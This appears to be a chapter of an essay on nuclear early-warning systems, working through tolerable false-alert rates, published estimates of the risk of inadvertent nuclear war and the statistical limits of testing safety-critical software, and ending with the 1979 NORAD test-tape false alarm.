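Civil aviation has the best-known numerical limit. Regulators expect any one failure condition that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, traces the figure to British work on Concorde in the 1960s:

1. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
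2. They estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused about 10 per cent of these accidents, so they limited all such accidents together to one per 10 million hours.
3. They assumed that no more than 100 different system failures could destroy the aircraft, and divided the allowance equally among them. Each therefore got one per billion hours.

The limits are looser for less severe failures. A failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people may occur no more than once in 10 million hours, and one that would significantly reduce safety margins may occur no more than once in 100,000 hours.

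The guidance also warns engineers not to rely on the number alone. With rare exceptions, no single failure may destroy the aircraft, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be. A favourable calculation is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of mistakes by crews or maintenance staff, so the figure largely leaves them out.

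An early-warning system runs for about 8,800 hours a year. If it met the airliner limit for one type of catastrophic failure, that failure would occur about once in 114,000 years. If 100 types of failure each just met the limit, one of them would occur about every 1,100 years, a risk of about 4 per cent over 50 years. A warning system built to the airliner standard could therefore miss the target of 1 per cent in 50 years, and its failure might kill several hundred thousand times as many people as a crash.

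The British officials could also start from a record of crashes. The FAA has kept their figure because aircraft designed under the whole set of rules have had an acceptable safety record. No comparable record exists for nuclear war.

Limits for nuclear warheads are stricter still. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* gives these maximum probabilities of an accidental nuclear explosion:

| Situation | Limit |
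|---|---|
| Normal storage, transport and handling | 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime |
| A credible accident, such as a fire, crash or lightning strike | 1 in a million per accident |
| The conventional explosive goes off at a single point | 1 in a million chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT |

Designers meet these limits mainly by isolating the firing circuits from stray electricity. For a hypothetical stockpile of 4,000 warheads, the first limit allows a 1 in 250,000 chance that at least one will explode during its lifetime. The total risk allowed under the second limit rises with the number of serious accidents, and a hundred would bring it to 1 in 10,000.

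The limits for normal conditions and accidents apply only before the warhead receives the signals that enable it to explode. If a president orders a launch because of a false alert and the warhead explodes over a city, the warhead has still met its safety standard. The Department of Defense (2014) also requires measures to prevent inadvertent launches, but that standard includes no numerical limit.

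Critics of launch on warning have been no more precise. Borning argued that a computer whose failure could help start a nuclear war must meet a higher standard than any other computer, but gave no figure. He also quoted congressional testimony by Blair, who called the American warning system "fairly fault tolerant" but not tolerant enough to justify relying on it.

### How many convincing alerts would be real

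Anyone setting a limit on false alerts also has to consider how rare real attacks are. Suppose that real attacks happen once every 1,000 years and always produce a convincing alert, while convincing false alerts happen once every 100 years. In 1,000 years officers would see one real alert and ten false ones, so a president who believed every convincing alert would be wrong ten times out of eleven.

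A convincing alert is more likely to be real than false only if false alerts are rarer than attacks, which in this example come once in 1,000 years. For 99 per cent of convincing alerts to be real, false ones could occur only about once in 100,000 years. The limit becomes stricter as deliberate attacks become less likely.

The tolerable rate of false alerts also depends on the stakes. Let a be the yearly rate of real attacks and f the yearly rate of convincing false alerts. Let B be the harm a country avoids by launching promptly in a real attack, and M the harm it does by launching when there is no attack. Launching on every convincing alert does more good than harm, on average, only if aB is greater than fM, so f must be below aB/M. If real attacks come once in 1,000 years and a mistaken launch is nine times as bad as waiting during a real attack, convincing false alerts must come less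 than once in 9,000 years. A country that can retaliate from submarines loses less by waiting, so its B is smaller and its limit is stricter.

In a crisis a real attack is more likely, so officers have good reason to take the same alert more seriously. According to a passage from Blair in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Positive reports from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a severe crisis, intelligence might already provide one of those reports, so a single false sensor report could be enough to produce the warning. NORAD also considered treating the unexplained loss of a sensor as evidence of attack. These rules would raise the rate of convincing false alerts when real attacks became more likely, so the share of alerts that were real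 might not rise.

### Garwin's calculation and Borning's reply

A calculation can produce a tiny probability and still leave out most of the risk. Borning's example was a proposal by Richard Garwin, a physicist and defence consultant, who wanted the United States to be able to launch about 50 land-based missiles on satellite warning if its submarines became vulnerable. The missiles could take off unarmed and arm only after receiving a coded command in flight.

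Garwin considered whether lightning or electrical noise might produce a signal that matched a launch code. He multiplied the number of stray signals a year by the chance that any one would match. He expected less than one stray signal a year. He calculated that even if 1,000 arrived every minute and a single 20-digit code were enough to fire the missiles, the risk would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

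A thousand signals a minute is about 526 million a year, and a 20-digit code has 100 billion billion possible values. At that rate, random signals would match the code about once every 190 billion years.

Borning accepted the calculation as "correct in a narrow sense" but called it "most misleading" because it ignored everything else that might go wrong. Garwin's plan gave up two-sensor confirmation, since it would launch the missiles on satellite data alone. Soviet officers who saw 50 missiles approaching might also retaliate without waiting to learn whether the missiles were armed.

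The total risk is the sum of the risks from every path to a launch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a convincing false alert comes once a century and leads to a launch order one time in 100. The yearly probability from that path alone is 1 in 10,000, about 20 million times the probability Garwin calculated for his path. A longer code would not reduce this risk, because a president who believed the alert would send the correct code.

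Garwin proposed launching the missiles unarmed partly because the sensors might give a false warning, and he limited their number so that a mistaken launch would not use up the whole force. It was fair to calculate how secure the codes were, but that calculation could not show that the whole plan met a tolerable error rate.

### How often American systems have raised false alerts

The best public counts come from the conferences that American officers hold when a sensor reports a possible attack. A Missile Display Conference is fairly routine. A Threat Assessment Conference is more serious, and a Missile Attack Conference brings in the president. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used counts for 1977 to 1983:

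| Type of conference | Number per year | Total over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | 43 to 255 | 999 |
| Threat Assessment Conference | 0 or 2 | 6 |
| Missile Attack Conference | 0 | 0 |

Officers resolved more than 99 per cent of the reports at the first level. A warning centre can tolerate 100 or more reports a year if its staff can dismiss each one within minutes and nobody outside reacts. The tolerable rate is much lower for reports that send bomber crews to their aircraft, and lower still for those that reach the president.

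Not all of the six serious cases came from faulty equipment. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* describes one from 15 March 1980, when a Soviet submarine fired four missiles in a training exercise and one of them appeared to be heading for the United States.

Barrett and colleagues treat Russia's 1995 alert, which followed the launch of a Norwegian research rocket, as roughly equivalent to a Missile Attack Conference. The six American cases are weak evidence of how often a serious false alert would reach the president. If each had a 10 per cent chance of reaching him, there would still be a 53 per cent chance that none did.

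In the model that Barrett and colleagues built, halving the number of false alerts reduces the estimated risk by less than half, because every alert that officers dismiss is also some evidence that they can dismiss the next one. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the more such incidents occur, the greater the chance that one will lead to disaster, which is true if each carries the same risk.

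### Estimates of the yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues estimated how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alert. They assumed that false alerts arrive at random at the rates recorded from 1977 to 1983. In their model, some alerts become serious enough to reach a national leader, who launches with some probability. In a crisis, a report from a single sensor can also reach the leader if officers cannot explain it in time. The researchers gave each uncertain number a range, then ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges.

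The median estimate was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean was 2 per cent. Ninety per cent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent. In a second version, leaders could launch on a false alert only during a crisis. The median fell to 0.3 per cent and the mean to 1 per cent, with a range from 0.001 to 5 per cent.

The most important inputs were based on almost no data. For calm periods, the researchers estimated a leader's chance of launching from a single case, the Norwegian rocket. Given that one decision not to launch, their statistical rule produced an average probability of one in three that the next leader would launch. For crises they had no cases, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. If the true figure for calm periods were 1 in 100, that part of the estimated risk would fall by a factor of more than 30.

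The researchers advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. In one such result, crises take up less than 0.2 per cent of the time but account for roughly half the risk in the main version. The researchers assumed that crises would most likely come once in 50 years and last between 13 and 30 days. In another result, the median risk falls from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gives leaders more time to decide.

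In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman studied near misses instead. He illustrated the approach with Concorde, whose certification had produced the one-in-a-billion limit. Concorde had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and the leaking fuel caught fire. Before then, its tyres had failed at 10 to 100 times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than 10 per cent of those failures had punctured a tank. Investigators could have used these figures to estimate the risk before anyone died.

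Hellman looked for similar partial sequences on the way to nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo before another officer dissuaded him. Hellman thought about 25 per cent was a reasonable estimate of the probability that the captain would have fired it. From such cases he put the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year, though elsewhere he gives a range of roughly 0.3 to 3 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, there would be a 57 per cent chance of a nuclear war during the 85-year life of a child born today. His estimate covers wars from every cause, including deliberate attacks.

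A third approach is to ask people for forecasts. Open Nuclear Network (2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Participants typically spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words explaining their answers. According to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, the median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that a nuclear event would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, while the superforecasters gave 1 per cent.

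The table converts all these central estimates to the same periods. For the forecasts, it assumes that the risk stays constant from 2024.

| Method | Event | Chance per year | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of false alerts, main version | US or Russian launch on a false alert | 0.9% | 36% |
| Same model, launches only in crises | US or Russian launch on a false alert | 0.3% | 14% |
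| Analysis of near misses | Major nuclear war from any cause | About 1% | 39% |
| Experts' forecasts | Nuclear event killing over 10 million people | 0.24% | 11% |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | Nuclear event killing over 10 million people | 0.05% | 2% |

All five exceed the target of 1 per cent in 50 years, or 0.02 per cent a year. This does not prove that warning systems miss the target, because the last three rows include wars that no computer error would cause. The target is the lowest value in the range for the main version of the false-alert model, and the range for the crisis-only version extends well below it.

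No estimate isolates how much computers contribute to the risk of nuclear war. Borning thought a computer or operator error by itself was probably not a significant cause of nuclear war compared with other dangers, such as an error during a crisis. NTI's *A Perfect Record* notes that analysts have little data on an event that has never happened. A RAND report on misread warnings found that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

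### Whether any rate is tolerable

Some people reject the idea of a tolerable rate for an error that could start a nuclear war, partly because the rate given by the formula H/C falls towards zero as the harm C grows without limit. Hellman reports the argument that the loss of life from human extinction is not finite, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born. A nuclear war would also leave little chance to learn from the mistake, whereas aviation regulators can change the rules after a crash.

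If the yearly risk of disaster is constant, however small, disaster becomes almost certain over a long enough period. A risk of 1 in 5,000 a year gives a 63 per cent chance of disaster in 5,000 years. James Schlesinger, a former US defence secretary, expected his country to depend on nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity". Robert McNamara, another former defence secretary, predicted that relying on nuclear weapons indefinitely would destroy nations.

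The total risk can stay limited if the yearly risk keeps falling. If the risk of war were 1 per cent a year in the first decade and halved every decade after that, the chance of a war ever happening would be about 18 per cent. A constant rate can be tolerable only for a limited period, and the government has to say how long.

The opposing argument is that every option carries risk. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project concluded that the country had to accept some danger of accidents to keep the ability to retaliate. A military that waits for more evidence may fail to respond to a real attack, and a country that gives up its nuclear weapons may face an enemy that has kept some. Barrett and colleagues note that critics think total disarmament and some plans to make missiles slower to launch could create dangerous instabilities.

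Someone who believes a loss would be unlimited can still choose the option least likely to cause it. A rule against taking any risk of such a loss gives no guidance if every option carries some risk of it, because the rule excludes them all. Hellman, who considers the present risk far too high, would accept 1 in 100 million a year, which he compares to the risk of an asteroid impact that would cause human extinction.

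Every option carries risk, so supporters of a particular system have to show that it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose launch on warning adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a mistaken war, and deliberate attacks would otherwise come once in 1,000 years on average. If both kinds of war are equally bad, the policy has to deter at least one in ten of those attacks to be worthwhile. General Ellis of Strategic Air Command told Congress that the option to launch on warning was useful because an enemy could never be sure that the United States would not use it. That is a reason to expect some deterrence, but it does not show how much.

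The comparison may also give different results in calm periods and in crises. Borning expected that a government adopting launch on warning would almost certainly activate it only during crises, and he took this as an admission that the government did not fully trust its warning system. This would reduce the hours in which a false alert could trigger a launch, but officers would be most likely to believe a false alert during those hours. A yearly average could hide that danger, so a government would need a separate limit for crises.

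## Testing whether an error rate has been met

The obvious way to test whether a system meets the error rate a government has set as tolerable is to run the system many times and count its mistakes. This works for moderate error rates but is impractical for very low ones, because testers have to wait too long for a failure.

### How many tests a low error rate needs

Suppose a program mishandles each input with probability p, and one failure does not affect the chance of another. The program handles one input correctly with probability 1 − p, and n inputs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure in n inputs is therefore:

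1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the probability of failure per test, is 1 in 1,000, the program has a 37 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence that p is below 1 in 1,000. The program would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests, so a clean run of 3,000 is much better evidence.

More generally, when p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), which falls to 0.05 when np is about 3. Passing n tests without a failure therefore supports an error rate of at most 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a program with a higher rate would pass all n tests less than 5 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate the limits for both confidence levels for engineers who certify industrial safety systems.

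The last two rows below apply the rule to the target of a 1 per cent chance of error in 50 years.

| Tolerable error rate | Tests without failure, 95% confidence | Tests without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1.8 million (a computer that decides once a day) | 5.5 million | 8.4 million |
| 1 in 50 million (a system that sees 10,000 harmless launches a year) | 150 million | 230 million |

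In ordinary operation, either of the last two systems would take about 15,000 years to pass at 95 per cent confidence, because the test has to last three times as long as the 5,000 years in which the target allows one error. Running many copies of the program at once would not help if they all received data from the same satellites, because they would make the same mistakes.

A good system could also easily fail such a test. A system whose true error rate was exactly at the limit would pass only 5 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, its true error rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the limit.

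The historical record can prove little under the same rule. No country has fired nuclear missiles on a false alert since the Thule radar began operating in 1960. If those 66 years count as one test of the machines and the people together, the rule gives an upper limit of one mistaken launch in 22 years. A rate that high would give about a 90 per cent chance of a mistaken launch in the next 50 years. The true rate may be far lower, but this record cannot establish that, and the machines and procedures have changed many times since 1960.

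### Butler and Finelli's million-year test

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center. The paper covers software whose failure could kill, including software for aircraft, reactors and the arming of nuclear warheads. Its example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, which is close to the standard for airliners.

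Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before it failed, so testers with one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 100 copies running independently, they should expect to wait about 11,400 years, and with 10,000 copies, about 114 years.

Even these times are too short for a reliable estimate, because the first failure might come unusually early or late. Testers would need to see about three failures to reliably distinguish this system from one ten times worse, which would take an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies.

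The nuclear target in the table allows one error every 5,000 years, which is about 230 times looser than Butler and Finelli's target of one every 1.14 million years. It is still far too strict to check by watching a system operate at normal speed.

### Finding and repairing faults

Developers usually repair the faults that testing exposes, so a program should become more reliable. Statisticians have built "reliability growth" models that use the times between past failures to estimate how reliable the repaired program is. If the models were accurate, developers might not have to test the final version for so long.

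Butler and Finelli checked how much time this could save, using data from an experiment that Nagel and Skrivan had run for NASA on six programs. One program failed on 98 per cent of its inputs after the first repair, on 11 per cent after the second and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend in which each repair cut the failure rate by about three quarters.

They then calculated how many repairs the program would need to meet the one-in-a-billion standard while handling ten inputs a second. In 10 hours it would receive 360,000 inputs, so it could fail on no more than about three inputs in a million billion. On the fitted trend, the developers would have to find and remove 23 faults. The last of these would cause a failure only once in about 107 trillion inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years on average. Across the six programs, this time ranged from 45,000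 to 680,000 years.

This calculation favours the models, because it assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data and that every repair works. Data from a real command-and-control system show the same slowdown on a smaller scale. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimated the system's average time to its next failure at several points during testing:

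| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated average time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini had seen the same pattern in other programs. Developers first remove the faults that cause frequent failures, so each later repair takes longer and improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. If its errors were serious enough, one such fault in a warning system would be enough to reach the limit of one error in 5,000 years.

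Repairs can also add new faults. Most growth models assume that each repair succeeds, or that good and bad repairs average out. Littlewood and Strigini objected that a bad repair could make a safety-critical program worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair was to run the program again for a long time. They also cited evidence that some large programs stop improving because each further repair is as likely to do harm as good.

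A cautious assessor should therefore keep the earlier test results when testing restarts on a repaired program. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a rule from 1997 under which the assessor keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the repair changed nothing. In the paper's example, a program that never fails must handle 4,602 demands to pass. One failure raises the total to 9,229, and nine raise it to 46,239.

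### What a failure-free period is worth

The rule of 3/n puts a limit on the error rate, but a government may prefer to know how likely the system is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answered this with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with some belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. For an assessor who starts with no information, they derived a simple formula. If a system has run for a time T without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

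T / (T + t)

When t equals T, the chance is one half, so a system that has worked for ten years has even odds of working for another ten. It has only a 1 in 11 chance of working for another hundred. The assessor must already have seen a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. The formula gives a 43 per cent chance of a mistaken launch in the next 50 years, based on the 66 years without one.

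Few people would accept that last figure, because they know more than the number of years without a launch. They also know that officers check alerts and that leaders have strong reasons to hesitate. Bayesian statistics allows an assessor to include such knowledge in the starting belief, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after a test of only 1,000 has to believe almost the whole claim before the test begins.

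Such a belief could come from a developer's good record. Suppose a developer has used the same method on n earlier systems and every one met its target. Starting from no information, the chance that the next one will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten would leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next system falls short. Even this assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

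Salako and Muhammad examined how much the answer depends on details of the starting belief that nobody can justify. Under their method, the assessor states only a few probabilities, such as the chance that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and the calculation uses the least favourable starting belief that fits them. In their main example, the assessor wants a 99 per cent chance that the software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. A conventional calculation, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, requires the 4,602 failure-free demands mentioned above. Their method requires between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on which probabilities the assessor states. For some starting beliefs, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure.

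Their result shows that an assessor can misjudge the required testing by a factor of ten without contradicting the evidence, though it does not make the conventional calculation wrong. The method also assumes that failures are independent, and related work by Salako and a colleague found that small departures from independence can change the answer considerably.

### Systems that can be tested quickly

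The million-year figure is for a program that receives ten inputs a second. A program that receives fewer inputs has fewer chances to fail, so it can meet the same standard with a higher error rate per input. Confirming that higher rate requires fewer tests, which testers can finish quickly if each takes a fraction of a second. Butler and Finelli calculated this effect, keeping the one-in-a-billion standard and assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second.

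| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a second | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

If the program receives one input a month, a 10-hour mission contains an average of about one seventieth of an input. The program is therefore allowed to fail on about 1 input in 14 million. Running 14 million tests at a tenth of a second each takes 16 days.

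This is the best reply to the claim that nobody can test for very low error rates, and it applies to some nuclear tasks. A computer that decides once a day whether an attack is under way needs 5.5 million failure-free tests, which would take about six days at the same speed. The system that sees 10,000 harmless launches a year would need about six months of testing.

Butler and Finelli thought their table too optimistic. A program that receives inputs slowly usually does more work on each one, so each input takes longer to test. Somebody also has to check each answer, which may take longer than producing it. But computers have become far faster and cheaper since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their own earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers could now simulate very extensive testing. The main doubts were now about the equipment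 that generates the tests and the method for judging the answers. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that this equipment hides failures, a billion successful tests cannot justify much more than 95 per cent confidence.

They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, on how reliable anyone could show software to be. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence its owners can collect. For a launch or warning decision, the scarce evidence is realistic test cases.

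### Why the test cases must resemble real crises

The rule of 3/n holds only if the tests have the same mix of inputs as real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix must be identical, not just similar. In their example, a rare combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode. A log of normal use might contain millions of successes and never include that combination. If the combination occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will fail each time it does, even though the inputs are otherwise the same.

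A program's failure rate therefore depends on its setting, so its owners cannot measure it in one place and rely on it in another. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the reliability of an operating system varied greatly from site to site. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) extends the point to AI systems that generate text. A crisis changes a warning system's setting even though its owners stay the same, because forces move, crews change their routines and an enemy may interfere with the sensors.

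Suppose one demand in 10,000 comes during a crisis and the system mishandles 1 in 20 of these (both numbers are invented). Its overall error rate is then at least 1 in 200,000, nine times the limit for the computer that decides once a day. If all 5.5 million test cases are from peacetime, the system may pass every one and still exceed that limit.

Testers could instead set a separate limit for crises and test for it directly. To show that a system would make an error in no more than 1 crisis in 1,000, they would need 3,000 realistic crises without a failure. Only a handful of real crises have occurred, and they did not all involve the current sensors or forces. The rest would have to be simulated, and a simulation includes only the situations its designers thought of, as Thompson argued about the moon.

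A crisis is also difficult to divide into separate tests. The statistics are valid only if nothing left in the program's memory from one test can affect the next. Ladkin and Littlewood show that a program with a memory can still qualify if its operators reset it regularly, but all its inputs between one reset and the next then count as a single test. A warning system that tracks objects continuously through a two-week crisis may therefore provide only one test in that time. Ladkin and Littlewood doubt the value of a log of 100 million failure-free hours from an operating system because each long sequence of inputs had probably occurred only once.

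Fast testing is still useful where engineers understand the causes of error well. They can record sunlight, meteors and harmless launches, vary the recordings, and check the simulated versions against what real sensors detect. The thousands of real launches each year also provide new test cases. If the system correctly handled 10,000 launches a year for ten years, that record would support an error rate of about 1 in 33,000. This would be useful evidence about peacetime operation, but the rate is about 1,500 times higher than 1 in 50 million.

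Tests can also show what a system's failures look like, which a failure rate doesn't measure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds that aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields aim for failures that are predictable as well as rare. The alarm at Thule was easier to dismiss because it came without any predicted impacts. A false alert with a full set of predicted impacts would be more dangerous even if it were equally rare.

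### Whether software failures are random at all

Some engineers reject the whole statistical approach. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that software does not have a constant probability of failure, so the calculations rest on a false assumption. They describe a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. The program works until the counter passes its maximum of 65,535 and returns to zero. A tester who stopped after 65,535 successes would be highly confident in a program that was certain to fail on its next run. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without an error before failing on 29 February 2020.

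Ladkin and Littlewood accept that a program always does the same thing in exactly the same circumstances, but say that those circumstances arise at random. They require a reset between tests, which would exclude the counter, and an identical mix of inputs, which would exclude the calendar because no test covered a leap day. Daniels and Tudor reply that engineers rarely know all the ways in which a program depends on its surroundings. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves describe a developer who assured assessors that some software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors jammed the signals, the software soon stopped working properly.

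If Daniels and Tudor are right, a long run of successful tests is even weaker evidence of reliability than the rule of 3/n implies. They do not conclude that the software is unsafe, and they point out that airlines had about 27,000 commercial jets in service in 2021, and that in nearly 30 years no passenger jet had been lost because software developed to the industry's main standard failed to meet its requirements. The standard prescribes how software is developed and checked, but does not require a measured failure rate.

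This is impressive evidence, but no warning system can be used on the same scale. If each jet flies 3,000 hours a year, a fleet of that size accumulates about 2.4 billion hours in 30 years. If all that flying counts as one test, the rule of 3/n gives an upper limit of about one loss in 800 million hours. This estimate is generous because the fleet was once smaller and the aircraft use different programs. Airlines have in effect carried out much of the test that Butler and Finelli thought impossible, but they did it by flying passengers. A single warning system would need about 270,000 years to accumulate as many hours.

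The record also omits accidents in which the software met its requirements. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the runway at Warsaw, partly because its software delayed the brakes on the wings and engines until both main landing-gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified. Daniels and Tudor call requirements the weak link and want engineers to write them in mathematical languages that expose gaps and contradictions. That would help more with a rule about landing gear than with one about recognising an attack, because nobody has a complete description of what an attack looks like.

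### Combining tests with proof

We can test a device's error rate without understanding how it works, because 3,000 successes on inputs drawn at random from real use support a rate of 1 in 1,000 whatever the mechanism. *AI and World Models* (2026) raises a sound objection to the stronger claim that a device is perfect. The paper considers a device that has learned a huge collection of multiplication facts and has no simpler theory behind it. If the device passes 120 tests, the paper argues, we know only that it works in those 120 cases, and no finite number of successes need make us nearly certain that it is correct in every case. People trust a pocket calculator without testing every pair of numbers because they understand how it multiplies. We need to understand how a device works to be more confident in it than the number of tests justifies, or to trust it in conditions the tests did not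 cover.

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way to use both kinds of evidence. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two separate systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for a believable claim that it has no faults, so its owners had to show only that it would fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The other is much simpler and does not rely on software.

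Engineers cannot normally multiply the failure rates of two such systems, because a situation that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby avoided this problem by asking a different question about the simple system. They asked for the probability that it contains any fault at all that could cause a dangerous failure:

1. Let P be the probability that the complex system fails on a given demand. Testing can provide this figure.
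2. Let Q be the probability that the simple system is imperfect. Proof, inspection and testing can make this small.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does.
4. Both systems then fail together with a probability of at most P × Q. The multiplication is valid because a simple system is either perfect or not, whichever demand arrives.
5. Add C, the probability of a mistake that affects both systems, such as a shared misunderstanding of what they are meant to do.

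The total is approximately C + P × Q. In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, P is 1 in 1,000 and Q is 1 in 100, which gives a failure probability of about 1 in 50,000. Supporting that figure at 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take 150,000 failure-free demands, whereas the complex system needs only about 3,000 to support its figure of 1 in 1,000.

Improving the two systems further brings little benefit, because C soon accounts for most of the total. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* repeats the calculation with Q reduced to 1 in 1,000, and the total falls only to about 1 in 90,000. AI has begun to make proofs easier to produce, which can reduce Q but does little about a misunderstanding that both systems share. The value of C comes from a limit that British nuclear regulators place on such claims, and it is a judgement rather than a measurement.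 *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, has since extended the method to a simple system that is only "quasi-perfect".

The method suits a reactor because shutting down is nearly always safe. Littlewood and Rushby warn that letting either system act alone raises the chance of unnecessary action. For missile warning, a designer could instead require both programs to agree before the system raises an alarm. The formula would then apply to false alerts, but the system would miss more attacks, as with two-sensor confirmation.

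The simple program would also need a rule that correctly separated attacks from everything else. In 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main flight displays went blank. A monitoring program had received data showing the aircraft rolling faster than 40 degrees a second. The data were correct, but the program's designers had considered such a speed implausible, so the program treated the data as an electronic fault and triggered a reset. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its designers required, so proving its software correct would not have helped. They conclude that the reliability of such a rule has to be measured case by case, because the rule may work well in some situations and badly in others.

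The number of false alerts produced by an error rate of 1 in 50,000 depends on how often the system has to decide. If the two programs judged 10,000 harmless launches a year, they would produce a false alert about every five years. If they judged only the alerts serious enough for a Threat Assessment Conference, of which there were six between 1977 and 1983, they would wrongly confirm one about every 58,000 years, well within the target of one error in 5,000 years. To make that claim, however, the testers would have to show that the complex program errs on no more than 1 in 1,000 alerts of that kind. This would take about 3,000 realistic examples, far more than the six alerts that occurred in those seven years.

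## Tracing faults and adding backups

Testing shows how often a system gives wrong answers, but not why. Engineers make errors rarer by tracing how a fault in one part could spread to the rest of the system, then adding safeguards to block it.

Engineers can trace faults forward to their effects or backward to their causes. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they consider what would happen if each part broke. In a fault tree, they start with an unwanted event, such as a false attack appearing on a command post's screen, and work back to the faults that could cause it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault trees in the early 1960s to study what might launch a Minuteman missile by accident. If any one of several rare faults could cause the event, its probability is roughly the sum of their probabilities. If all of them have to occur together, and they are independent, its probability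 is the product of theirs. A backup helps because it then takes two faults to cause an event that one could have caused before.

### The test data of 9 November 1979

In 1979 NORAD tested new software on the 427M system, the same computers that handled live warnings. On 9 November a simulated Soviet attack from one of these tests appeared on the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because nobody could explain how the simulation had reached the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after a four-month investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

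Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) that the error spread because the computers automatically forwarded warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without the president on board, and ten fighters also took off.

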